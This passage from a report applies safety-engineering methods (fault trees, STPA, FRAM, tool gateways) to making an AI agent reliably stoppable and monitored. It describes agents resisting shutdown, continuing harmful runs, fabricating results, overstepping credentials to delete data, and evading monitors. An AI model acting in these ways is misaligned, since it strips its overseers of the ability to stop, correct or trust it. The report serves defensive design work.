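The 0.005 may also be too low, even if it matches the identity service's records for the whole year. In the health-check accident described earlier, the agent shut down the identity service just when the operator needed to stop the agent. The relevant figure is how often the service is down when somebody wants to stop the agent, because a malfunctioning agent can cause both the outage and the need to stop it. Vesely and colleagues account for this dependence by writing the event as "B given the occurrence of A".

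Nuclear analysts estimate parameters such as β from records of past failures. According to a risk assessment guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), plant operators have mostly replaced the beta factor with models that can also represent a cause that disables only some of the parts. For a group of two parts, the usual replacement has the same parameters as the beta factor model. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where data are scarce, and there are hardly any data for an agent's stop routes.

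A team can at least check whether its guess at β matters. With the shared identity service, raising β from 0.01 to 0.3 raises the total only from 0.005 to 0.008, so the service is the first thing to repair whatever β is. Once the console has its own login, the same change raises the total from about 0.0002 to 0.003, so the company then needs to know what else the two routes share.

### Ariane 5 and identical spares

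The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket is the classic case of a spare failing along with the original. On 4 June 1996, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed.

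Both units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large. The standby unit detected an error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. Kaynar and colleagues' agents accepted faulty tool results in much the same way.

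The conversion belonged to a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had analysed seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values could never get too large.

Lions criticises a bias in the Ariane programme towards random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit after a random failure is reasonable, because the spare is probably fine. But a design error is also in the spare, which receives the same input. For this fault β was effectively 1, so the standby unit gave no protection. Both units were healthy until their own software switched them off. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, says that the corrections would include reviewing how the rocket handles double failures and no longer shutting down the processor when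 a unit detects a fault.

Two copies of the same stop program would have the same weakness, so an oddly formatted task name that crashes one will probably crash the other. The company could buy or write a different program for each route, but even different designs can share a part. The NRC describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where emergency water pumps driven by electric motors and ones driven by steam turbines both failed because of the packing that sealed them.

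### How to search for shared causes

Vesely and colleagues describe a systematic search in which a team lists headings, such as manufacturer, location, temperature, maintenance and operators, and records each part's entry under each heading. The team then picks out the minimal cut sets whose members all have the same entry under at least one heading, because a cause that affects only some of the members can't bring about the top event by itself.

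The headings for a nuclear plant are mostly physical. An agent needs others, and the travel company's sheet might look like this after the console has received its own login:

| Heading | Console stop | Revocation | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Console login | Identity service login | No |
| Network | Company's remote-access link | Company's remote-access link | Yes |
| Host | Server 1 | Server 2 | No |
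| Software version | Monthly system update | Monthly system update | Yes |
| Underlying model | None | None | No |
| Operators | One person on call | The same person | Yes |

If the operator works from home and the remote-access link fails, she can't use either route, so the link is another single point of failure. A bad system update could disable both servers on the same night, and the company can reduce that risk by updating them on different days. Both routes also depend on the same operator, so she can't use either if her laptop breaks or somebody has locked her accounts. If she is asleep, nobody has given a stop order yet, and that problem belongs in a different tree.

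Vesely and colleagues say that this last step, deciding which shared entries need action, is the hardest and takes the longest. The team should add each shared cause it finds to the tree as an event, and β should then cover only the shared causes nobody has identified. Otherwise the calculation counts some causes twice. The NRC reports a similar problem in some of its own plant models, which may overestimate the risk because the same part belongs to several overlapping groups.

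The entries also need testing, because a separation shown in a drawing may not exist in the running system. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an audit of 14 cases in which people test AI agents with public software. The team, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, published the audit in September 2026. The testers often put each agent in its own container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and treat the runs as independent.

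The team started two containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a widely used program, and both joined the same default network. Using only the program's ordinary way of running commands, the team started a small service in one container and read three newly generated markers from it in the other. The markers arrived intact, although the containers shared no files. When the team disabled the receiving container's network, the transfer failed, but the container could still run local commands. Another program, Harbor, gives each run its own network by default, and the same kind of attempt timed out there.

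The audit also found sharing above the network level. In one system for scoring agents' answers, different attempts at a task wrote their results to different files but used the same working folder, so one attempt could overwrite another's data. Some tests of web-browsing agents give each agent its own browser, but all the agents log in to the same application with shared accounts.

Wu and colleagues tested only whether data could pass between containers. They told the receiving container where to look and used no model, so the result doesn't show that agents would find the channel. The result is still enough for a common-cause search, where the first step is to establish what two parts share, before asking how often it causes trouble. OpenAI's package service was a shared connection of this kind between the agents that later broke into Hugging Face.

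### Agents and monitors that share a model

In the travel company's sheet, neither route has an entry for the underlying model, because no model has to process the stop order. In the OpenClaw incident, a model did have to process Yue's messages, and they failed to stop the agent. A shared model matters even more in a fault tree about detection. If the top event is "a harmful command runs unnoticed", an AND gate joins "the agent issues a harmful command" with "the monitor passes it". A company that builds the agent and the monitor on the same model can't safely treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities.

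Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term *monoculture collapse* for correlated weaknesses among agents built on similar models. The same input can mislead all of them. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared with Australian government support, separately lists *conformity bias*, where agents may reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them. Using models from different suppliers might reduce these shared weaknesses, but it wouldn't remove conformity bias, which depends on what the agents read from each other.

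Suppose a monitor misses one harmful command in ten, and the company adds another monitor with the same miss rate. If the two were independent, they would both miss one command in 100. Two copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same view of the agent's work, might both miss nearly one in ten. The company can measure the combined miss rate by giving both monitors the same harmful commands and counting how many get past both, which is more informative than testing each separately.

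An agent can be much more likely to take a harmful action when it continues a run that has already gone wrong. In their other experiment, Wu and colleagues tested four models in 20 scenarios with a harmful action available. On normal tasks, the models carried it out in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When the researchers gave them an unfinished run that was about to take the harmful action, and told them only to continue, the rate was 40% to 95%. Multiplying two agents' ordinary rates would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that one goes wrong and another, taking over its work, does too.

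The experiment is deliberately severe. The researchers chose a model for its weakened refusals, had it write the unfinished runs, and presented these to the tested models as their own earlier work. Each model had only one attempt per scenario. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for deployed agents, but the gap is far too wide to assume independence.

### Unknown rates and deliberate resistance

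Engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Vesely and colleagues reprint a table in which a pump fails to start about once in 1,000 attempts, with a likely range from about a third of that rate to three times that rate. They need only the right order of magnitude and remark that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)" in this kind of analysis.

For a language model, even the order of magnitude of a failure rate is usually unknown. Fabrication rates in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment differed almost fivefold between models, and they apply to only one set of tasks. A new model version or a reworded instruction could change them. Reid and colleagues consider scientific understanding of these models fundamentally limited, and recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records from real use and deliberate attacks. A figure like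 0.006 is reasonable for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, but it deserves little trust as a forecast of how often stops will fail.

A model that acts against a stop is a harder problem, because its behaviour isn't a random failure. In published experiments, some models have interfered with a shutdown that would have prevented them from finishing a task. An agent that does this acts when somebody wants to stop it. The 0.01 probability of failure for each route is then of little use, because it applies when nothing is trying to break the route.

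The tree is still useful if the team marks every basic event that the agent could cause with its tools and credentials, sets the chance of each to 1 and calculates again. The maintenance agent is allowed to shut down the identity service, so with the original console the top event becomes certain. With a separate console login, the chance is 0.01, because the operator can still use the console. The separate login therefore reduces the risk a hundredfold here, compared with about fivefold when failures were random. If the agent can also restart the console's server, the top event is certain again.

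This is a harsh test because it assumes that an agent will do whatever it can. It can't measure how likely resistance is. It also depends on a complete list of what the agent can reach, and such lists have gaps, as the unknown credential in event R2 shows. Even so, the team can run the test without knowing anything about the model's motives, and it directly identifies permissions that the company can remove.

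### What the tree shows without numbers

Vesely and colleagues describe the fault tree as a qualitative model that can also be evaluated with numbers. A team needs no probabilities to check a design rule that no single failure may defeat the stop. It can look for minimal cut sets with one member. The tree also shows which pairs of faults to rehearse, which parts the stop routes share and which events are within the agent's reach.

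A team that distrusts a fault tree's numbers should therefore still keep the tree. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods. An estimate that makes failure look very unlikely can do as much damage if it persuades managers that nobody needs to look for shared causes.

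Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the faults its analysts consider credible, so its cut sets omit any event nobody thought of. The tree also treats each event as either happening or not happening, although many failures are partial. A stop that takes 59 seconds counts as a success and one that takes 61 counts as a failure, even if the agent deletes nearly the same number of reservations in both cases.

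A stop can also cause harm when it works. Suppose the agent is moving bookings from one table to another, and the operator halts it after it has deleted the old rows but before it has written the new ones. The harness stops within two seconds, as designed, but the travellers lose their seats. The tree's top event, a failed stop, hasn't occurred, and the team couldn't have foreseen the harm from any of the tree's basic events.

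## Finding unsafe control when no part has failed

When a stop interrupts the agent halfway through moving bookings, travellers lose their seats even though the console, the harness and the database all worked correctly, so an engineer looking for a broken part won't find one.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which no part failed. One day, drivers couldn't get their rental cars off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. They gave false signals when the legs unfolded, as expected, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

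Here, "no part has failed" means that each part met its own requirements. There was still a fault in Avižienis and colleagues' terms, because a missing requirement can cause an error. Safety engineers would agree that both accidents had causes, but they disagree about which method gets a team to look for such causes before an accident.

### The objection to FMEA and fault trees

Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA and fault trees for their study of a coding agent inside an AI company but used neither. They argue that FMEA lists the ways individual parts fail, so it is less suited to risks that come from how the parts interact. Fault trees trace a bad outcome to failures of parts and miss dangerous states that arise while every part works. Fault trees and similar methods also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The researchers also ruled out a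 numerical estimate, because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps and there has been no catastrophic case on which to base a rate.

The objection is right about what the methods prompt people to look for. A fault tree for "paid bookings disappear" could include the event "the operator stops the agent halfway through a move". But somebody has to think of that event first, and a search for failures is unlikely to suggest it, because the stop works. The argument about triggers applies better to event trees, which start from a trigger and follow its consequences, than to fault trees, which start from the outcome.

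FMEA and fault trees still work well for questions about single faults, such as which ways of stopping an agent would fail if the identity service went down. Leveson and Thomas accept that engineers can analyse a system part by part if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together and don't affect one another through feedback. A row limit or a backup schedule comes close to meeting these conditions, but an operator and an agent that respond to each other don't meet them.

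### Losses, hazards and the control structure

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as a control problem. Its users assume that accidents happen when whoever should keep a system within safe limits gives a harmful command, gives none, or gives a good one that has no effect. The analysis has four steps.

In the first, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the travel company, the losses might be that a traveller who has paid is turned away, and that the company can't halt or undo changes to its bookings in time. Four hazards could lead to them:

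- H1: the records don't match what customers have paid for.
- H2: the records change faster than people can check and stop the changes.
- H3: the company has no recent good copy of its records.
- H4: customers and staff can't look up or make bookings.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual parts in them. "The query tool truncates a result" is a possible cause of H1, and a team that starts by listing causes tends to miss some. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazards are supposed to define it.

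The team then turns each hazard into a constraint by stating the opposite, such as "the records must match what customers have paid for". Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for each hazard. The system must stay out of the hazardous state, it must detect and leave that state if it occurs, and people must be able to recover if a loss has followed. Writing all three is useful for agents because companies often write down only the first.

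The second step is to draw who controls what, with commands pointing down and information pointing up. The table below gives the travel company's control structure in words. We assume the company has made the repairs suggested by the fault tree, so the console has its own login and token revocations reach the database within about ten seconds.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it gets back |
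|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Operator's rules and agent's permissions | Set a rule, grant a tool | A weekly report |
| Operator | Agent | Give a task, stop, release, revoke | Monitor's alerts, the log, the console's status light |
| Agent | Database, backups and services | Query, change, back up, restore, restart, shut down | Tool results, health checks |

An arrow in the drawing means that one party can send another a command, but the team does not assume that the other party will obey. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of what it controls. The operator's process model is what she believes the agent is doing. The agent's process model is mainly its context, so it will be wrong if the context contains a truncated list of reservations.

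Sometimes the drawing alone shows a flaw, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the information it needs. In this example, the status light shows whether the harness is running but not what the agent is doing, so the operator can't know whether a stop would interrupt a move.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step the team takes each command and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call such a command, in such a context, an *unsafe control action*. They distinguish four types:

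- The controller doesn't give a command that the situation requires.
- It gives a command that does harm in the situation.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends the command too soon or keeps it in force too long.

They claim that these types are provably complete. Even so, a team can miss a context, and identifying the contexts is most of the work. Each context must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes, because mistaken beliefs are causes and belong in the fourth step.

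The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. At the travel company, a stop command keeps the harness halted until the operator releases it, so all four types apply to it.

| Type | Context that makes the operator's stop command unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is deleting paid reservations | H1, H2 |
| Given | The agent has deleted old rows and not yet written the new ones | H1 |
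| Given | The agent has shut down the booking service for a repair and not yet restarted it | H4 |
| Too late | Backups of the damaged table have overwritten the last good one | H3 |
| Wrong order | The operator has already restored the database, and the agent is still deleting | H1 |
| Ended too soon | The truncated list is still in the agent's context | H1 |
| Kept too long | The nightly backup is due, and only the agent can make it | H3 |

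The first two rows require the operator to stop the agent at once if it is deleting the wrong rows, but not if it is halfway through a move. Her console looks the same in both cases, so training won't solve this. Either the console has to show her the difference, or an interrupted move has to be harmless. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing the constraint without choosing a solution at this stage, so that the team doesn't settle on the first one it thinks of.

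Someone searching for failures could easily miss the last row. An operator who keeps the agent halted over a weekend while she investigates is being careful, and the halt also keeps the old backups from being overwritten. But the company makes no new backups while the agent is halted, so every booking from that weekend exists in a single copy.

The agent's own commands need the same treatment. Its command to shut down a service is a single switch with no duration.

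| Type | Context that makes the agent's "shut down this service" command unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The booking service is selling seats twice, but its health check passes | H1 |
| Given | The identity service is healthy, and the operator needs it to revoke the agent's credentials | H2 |
| Too late | The booking service has been selling seats twice for an hour | H1 |
| Wrong order | The agent shuts down the database while the website is still taking payments | H1 |
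| Ended too soon or kept too long | Does not apply | |

A service can still stay off too long if the agent gives the restart command late or not at all. The team finds this problem when it examines that command. The stop table already includes one way it can happen. The agent shuts down the booking service for a repair, the operator sees something odd and halts the agent, and nobody is left to restart the service. Each row of an FMEA follows one failure, so no row would cover this chain, in which each command was reasonable by itself and nothing failed.

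The identity service stays in the second table, although the separate console login gives the operator another way to stop the agent. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed. STPA is a worst-case method, so its lists are long and do not indicate which entries are likely.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to have its effect. The team works its way around the control loop. Suppose the operator's stop comes too late to save the bookings. The cause could be in any of four places:

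- She has the right information, but a company rule obliges her to reach her manager first.
- The monitor's alert reaches her half an hour after the deletion.
- She acts in time, but stops a test copy of the agent whose console looks the same.
- The harness halts, but the database finishes a long deletion that it had already accepted.

Strictly speaking, in the last two cases the command was on time but its effect was late. The method covers both kinds, and the traveller at the airport can't tell them apart.

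Carlucci and colleagues carried out all four steps for their generic coding agent. The three controllers in their control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The main unsafe control action they discuss is the safety team's command to kill a running copy of the agent after it has produced harmful output. They give two general causes. Either the team sees the need to act but the approval procedure takes too long, or the warning signal reaches the team late. The kill command works in both cases, so testing it in isolation would not reveal the problem.

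Some of their other general causes fit the travel company closely. A cached credential can keep working after permissions change, as the agent's one-hour token originally did. A stop can interrupt a change after the old state is removed but before the new one is in place. A shutdown mechanism may need the cooperation of the program it is supposed to end, as Yue found when she sent stop messages to OpenClaw's chat. An experienced engineer could name most of these causes without STPA, but using STPA means checking for them on every command, including commands nobody was worried about.

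This thoroughness can produce more detail than a team can handle. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios from seven commands, and had to condense the scenarios into 35 general ones. They used a language model to generate the scenarios and a second copy to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) pursues that concern by applying STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed before validation errors are resolved. A team that uses a language model to save time should at least check the scenarios for its stop and restore commands by hand.

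### Prompts for systems that contain AI

General questions about control loops don't cover anything specific to AI, so Barrett and colleagues compiled a list of prompts for the fourth step. They took a simple loop, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI, and asked how the AI's characteristics could make each part inadequate. The middle column below paraphrases some of their prompts, and the last column applies them to the travel company.

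| Part of the loop | Possible cause | Question for the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off | Can staff run the bookings by hand on the busiest day? |
| Rules for deciding | People relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet | Which approvals has the company dropped, and on what evidence? |
| Operator's picture of the agent | The AI is more capable than its tests showed | What could the agent do with a credential it isn't supposed to find? |
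| Operator's picture of the agent | Conditions have changed since the tests | Has anyone tried the agent on a table as large as today's? |
| The agent | The AI obeys only commands that don't interfere with its goals | Does any stop route need the model to comply? |
| Commands and feedback | The AI gets the real operator rejected as an impostor | Can the agent change who may log in to the console? |

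One of the prompts concerns an AI that refuses a command because it recognises that obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. The maintenance agent could do this by finishing its move before it halts, and the travellers would keep their seats. From the console, however, the operator couldn't tell this apart from an agent resisting the stop. An exception for well-meant refusals would weaken her authority over shutdown, so it would be better to make the interruption harmless.

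Barrett and colleagues call the list preliminary and restrict it to systems already in operation. They leave out groups of interacting agents, so the list doesn't cover an incident like OpenAI's. They also leave out automated controllers, and the maintenance agent acts as one for the services it shuts down. They tried the prompts on one invented case, an intelligence agency's AI that watches chat groups for bomb threats, and found them easy to apply, which doesn't show that the prompts find the right causes.

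### Who may order a pause

Somebody must also have the authority to give a stop command. Carlucci and colleagues examined this with a related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers apply to a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. AI developers don't publish such a description, so the researchers assembled one for a generic developer from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and the law. They recorded 21 control relationships, noting who held each power and what information that person received.

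The documents describe technical controls such as monitoring and access restrictions in some detail, but give much less detail about who is in charge. For example, they don't name who has the power to pause or restrict a model, or to reroute its work to a weaker trusted model, when confidence in it drops. They also don't name who maintains the policy on what the model may access, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone notices when permissions accumulate.

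The researchers also report that a named executive may expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but they found nobody with authority to reduce deployment. This is somewhat overstated, because their own table gives the same executive decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is narrower than they report, in that the published material names someone who can let a model into use early but nobody who can withdraw it at short notice.

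These findings are about public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have internal owners for these powers. An outsider can reasonably ask a developer for the owners' names. Someone inside the company can check in minutes. If the travel company's manager can grant the agent a new tool but nobody is responsible for taking tools away, the agent's permissions will mostly grow. If the rules don't name who may halt the agent at three in the morning, the person on call may spend the first half hour finding out.

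### A time budget for the stop

The times to notice, decide and act also determine how much an agent changes before it stops. If it keeps working at a steady rate,

changes before the stop = changes per minute × (monitoring delay + time to decide + time to act).

The 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues questioned comes from OpenAI's published account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Suppose, for illustration, that the maintenance agent makes 10 changes a minute to customer records, and that the operator needs 5 minutes to decide and 1 minute to act. The agent then makes 10 × (30 + 5 + 1) = 360 changes before it stops.

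With a full 30-minute delay, the agent makes at least 360 changes, because the delay starts when an interaction ends. If the agent makes its first bad change 20 minutes before the end, it makes another 200 changes in that time, for a total of 560. Carlucci and colleagues note that some internal agents work for hours or a whole day without a break.

The formula also shows which improvement is worth paying for.

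| Change to the arrangement | Minutes before the stop | Changes before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 360 |
| Operator acts in 10 seconds | About 35 | About 352 |
| Operator decides in 1 minute | 32 | 320 |
| Monitor reports after 1 minute | 7 | 70 |
| Agent limited to 1 change a minute | 36 | 36 |

A faster stop button makes almost no difference here, although most people would probably try that first. The monitoring delay accounts for five-sixths of the total. Slowing the agent down helps even more than a much faster monitor, but it makes the agent less useful.

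The company should also work backwards from the harm to find how long the agent can safely run. If staff can correct at most 50 wrong records before travellers arrive at the airport, the agent may run for only 5 minutes at 10 changes a minute. Deciding and acting alone take 6 minutes, so even an instant alert would be too late. The company would have to limit the agent to about 1.4 changes a minute, hold its changes for review, or let the monitor halt it without waiting for a person.

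Carlucci and colleagues derive much the same remedies, slowing the agent or buffering its output until oversight catches up. But their constraint requires the delay of oversight to be "shorter than" the agent's speed, which compares a time with a rate. The comparison only makes sense after someone decides how many changes the company can tolerate.

That number can be zero, as it was for PocketOS's nine-second deletion. An action like this has to be checked before it happens. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that a shorter delay could eventually allow OpenAI's monitoring to check actions in advance.

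### Safeguards that drift together

The time budget can become outdated as the agent, the staff and the workload change. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is a way to study how ordinary variation in work can add up to an accident even when nobody has done anything unusual. The analyst lists the activities that keep a system running and how each depends on the others, then asks what would happen if several were at the lax end of their acceptable range at the same time.

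Carlucci and colleagues modelled their coding agent with six such activities. One of them, setting policies and permissions, affects how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how people review its work and when the monitor raises an alert. They describe how these can loosen together over weeks and months. Staff grant exceptions to the permission rules, someone deletes alert rules that have never caught anything real, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each decision is sensible by itself, and all of them respond to the same pressures.

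Suppose three independent safeguards each miss one harmful change in 10, so one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard drifts until it misses three in 10, 27 in 1,000 get past all three. Someone checking each safeguard separately would see only a threefold increase in misses, even though 27 times as many harmful changes now get through.

A model upgrade can produce the same kind of gap, because the company tuned its monitor and review rules to the old model's behavior and the new model behaves differently from its first day. If the maintenance agent's new model works twice as fast, it can make 720 changes during the 36-minute delay instead of 360, even though the monitor works as well as before. The team therefore has to redo the time budget before putting the new model into service.

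People's judgement can drift as well. In the same analysis, reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside the change, so they tend to check whether the change matches the explanation. Even reviewers who aren't rushed can miss a problem this way.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet observed them in this setting. FRAM relies on observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work is supposed to be done. The method also assumes that technology's performance varies little, an assumption they had to override for an AI agent. It further assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it is little help in analysing an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

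### Choosing between the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation comparing STPA with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped to develop and teach STPA, and their handbook does not include the data behind this claim. Their examples come from aircraft, ferries and spacecraft, not from AI agents.

The analyses of AI don't settle the matter. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA and fault trees on principle without trying them on their coding agent, so their results can't show what those methods would have missed. Barrett and colleagues say that they didn't compare STPA with alternatives and that they know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards. Neither analysis had an incident record to check against, whereas Shebl and colleagues could check two hospital teams' FMEA sheets against reported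 incidents.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They describe their own results as one defensible application of each method. A company that hires one consultant for an STPA study should therefore not treat the resulting list of hazards as complete. Asking two people to list the unsafe control actions separately, at least for the stop command, would show how much they disagree.

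Until there is a direct comparison, the choice has to rest on what each method asks and what the team already knows.

| Method | Starting point | Worth its cost when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part | The design exists and the team must choose what to repair first | Combinations, and harm from parts that work |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Several safeguards protect against the same severe outcome | Events nobody thought of |
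| STPA | Losses and the commands that could cause them | People and software both give commands, or the agent can affect its own controls | No ranking and no failure rates |
| FRAM | Everyday work | The system has run for months and someone can watch how people use it | Deliberate evasion |

A team can start STPA before the design exists, when changes are easiest to make, because it needs only one controller, one command and one thing under control. FMEA needs a list of parts, so for a new agent it makes sense to begin with the control structure and use FMEA once the parts are known.

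Because the travel company already has its agent and has only a small team, it could skip a full STPA study and apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the commands with the worst consequences: stop, release, restore, shut down a service and grant a permission. It should keep its FMEA sheet for the row limit and the credentials, and its fault tree for the stop routes. It can leave FRAM until the agent has been in use long enough for habits to form, but it should record now how its approvals and alerts are set, because otherwise nobody will later be able to tell how far they have drifted.

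## Limiting what a fault can do to tools and recovery

The travel company now has a list of faults and several possible repairs for most of them. To deal with the over-broad credential, it could remove permissions, make the worst commands reversible, add an alert or tell the agent to be careful.

Safety engineers have a settled order of preference for such choices. The US military's system safety standard puts removing the hazard first, according to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. If that isn't feasible, engineers should change the design to make an accident less severe or less likely, and after that add protective devices. An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, ends its list with warning devices, then procedures and training. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, uses much the same order but puts substituting something less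 dangerous second.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example for the maintenance agent | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Take away the permission to shut down the identity service | Works whatever the model outputs | A person has to do that job |
| Limit the effect | Keep deleted rows for 48 hours | Also covers mistakes nobody foresaw | Somebody must notice in time |
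| Detect it | Send an alert when a deletion includes paid reservations | Doesn't hold up the agent's work | People must react faster than the harm grows |
| Rely on procedure | Tell the agent to ask before restoring a backup | Takes a minute to write | Fails if the rule leaves the context or the model ignores it |

An instruction in the agent's context belongs in the last row, although it can look like part of the software. It is comparable to a written warning, which the military standard doesn't allow as the only safeguard against the two worst categories of hazard without a specific waiver, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*. PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its agent's configuration, as Crane says in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, and the agent deleted the database anyway.

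Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* explains that removing a hazard is usually cheap while engineers are still designing a process and expensive afterwards. An agent's permissions are a partial exception, because an administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes even when the agent is already in service, though finding out which jobs relied on it takes longer.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and what its design enables it to do. The report classes data deletion, financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. A designer can make deletions reversible, but can't undo an email that a customer has already read. The travel company should therefore make deletions reversible where it can, and reserve its operator's attention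 for actions that will stay irreversible.

### Credentials and the tool gateway

A narrow credential permits only the operations that one job needs, and a short-lived one expires soon after the job ends. When the operator asks the agent to clear out unpaid reservations, the identity service could issue the agent a ten-minute token to read the booking table and delete rows there. (This limit and the company's other figures are illustrative.) With that token the agent couldn't restart a service or touch a backup, whatever it had misread. It could still delete the wrong reservations, because the job requires permission to delete reservations. To prevent that, the database could reject any deletion of a row with a recorded payment, which would have saved all 1,800 reservations.

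Someone must write these permissions and update them whenever a job changes. If they leave one out, the job fails, and the agent may look for another way to do it. Crane says that PocketOS's agent had run into "a credential mismatch" before it deleted the volume with a token meant for other work. A narrow credential gives little protection if a broader one is on the same machine, so the company should first search for stray credentials.

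Approval rules need to be stored where compaction can't affect them. A *tool gateway*, a program that every tool call must pass through, can then enforce them. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes a design that keeps trusted rules in a registry outside the conversation. Ordinary code checks each action the model proposes against that registry and ignores the model's explanation. The design *fails closed*, meaning it blocks an action unless it can establish that the rules permit it.

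At the travel company, the gateway would hold any request to restore a backup. It would show the operator the backup's date and the number of newer bookings the restore would overwrite, and run the command only after she approved that particular restore. If compaction dropped the instruction to ask first, the agent would send the command without asking, but the gateway would still hold it.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much such a gate helps. Their system uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, checks the rules with ordinary code and then applies them to every tool call. They tested it on a public benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3%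 figure depends partly on a strict reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation. On a looser reading it is 36.8%, still far above the rate with the gate.

The gate didn't achieve this just by blocking work. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 such calls, down from 353, but it also became significantly more likely to complete the same task on every one of two, three or four attempts. On a separate banking test, success in ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. The gate blocked one legitimate payment in that test because the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker might also plant a false one.

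A gateway enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a correct one. The language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Another rule would have required a customer's approval just to check a flight's status. Yu and colleagues' checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the proposed shop rules because they couldn't work as written. The researchers also replayed the rules over records of runs without the gateway. In a third domain, used for development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs. A company can replay its rules over its own logs in the same way before it switches on a gateway.

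These results come from researchers at one company testing their own system. They include only violations of rules that code can express, such as "don't delete a row with a payment", and not violations of rules like "take care with customers' data".

### Dry runs and repeated calls

A *dry run* reports what a command would do without doing it. Before the agent deleted the rows, the gateway could have queried the database for how many of them had a recorded payment. The answer, 1,800, would have come from the database, so it wouldn't have depended on the truncated list. The designer has to choose a figure that would look wrong if the command were wrong, since the total number of rows might not have worried anyone.

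Railway offers people something similar. Abdelwahab describes *staged changes*, which collect modifications to a project so that a customer can review the differences before they take effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding an agent's external actions in a buffer until they were validated. But the data may change between the check and the real command, so the gateway should repeat the count just before it runs the command and cancel if the two counts differ.

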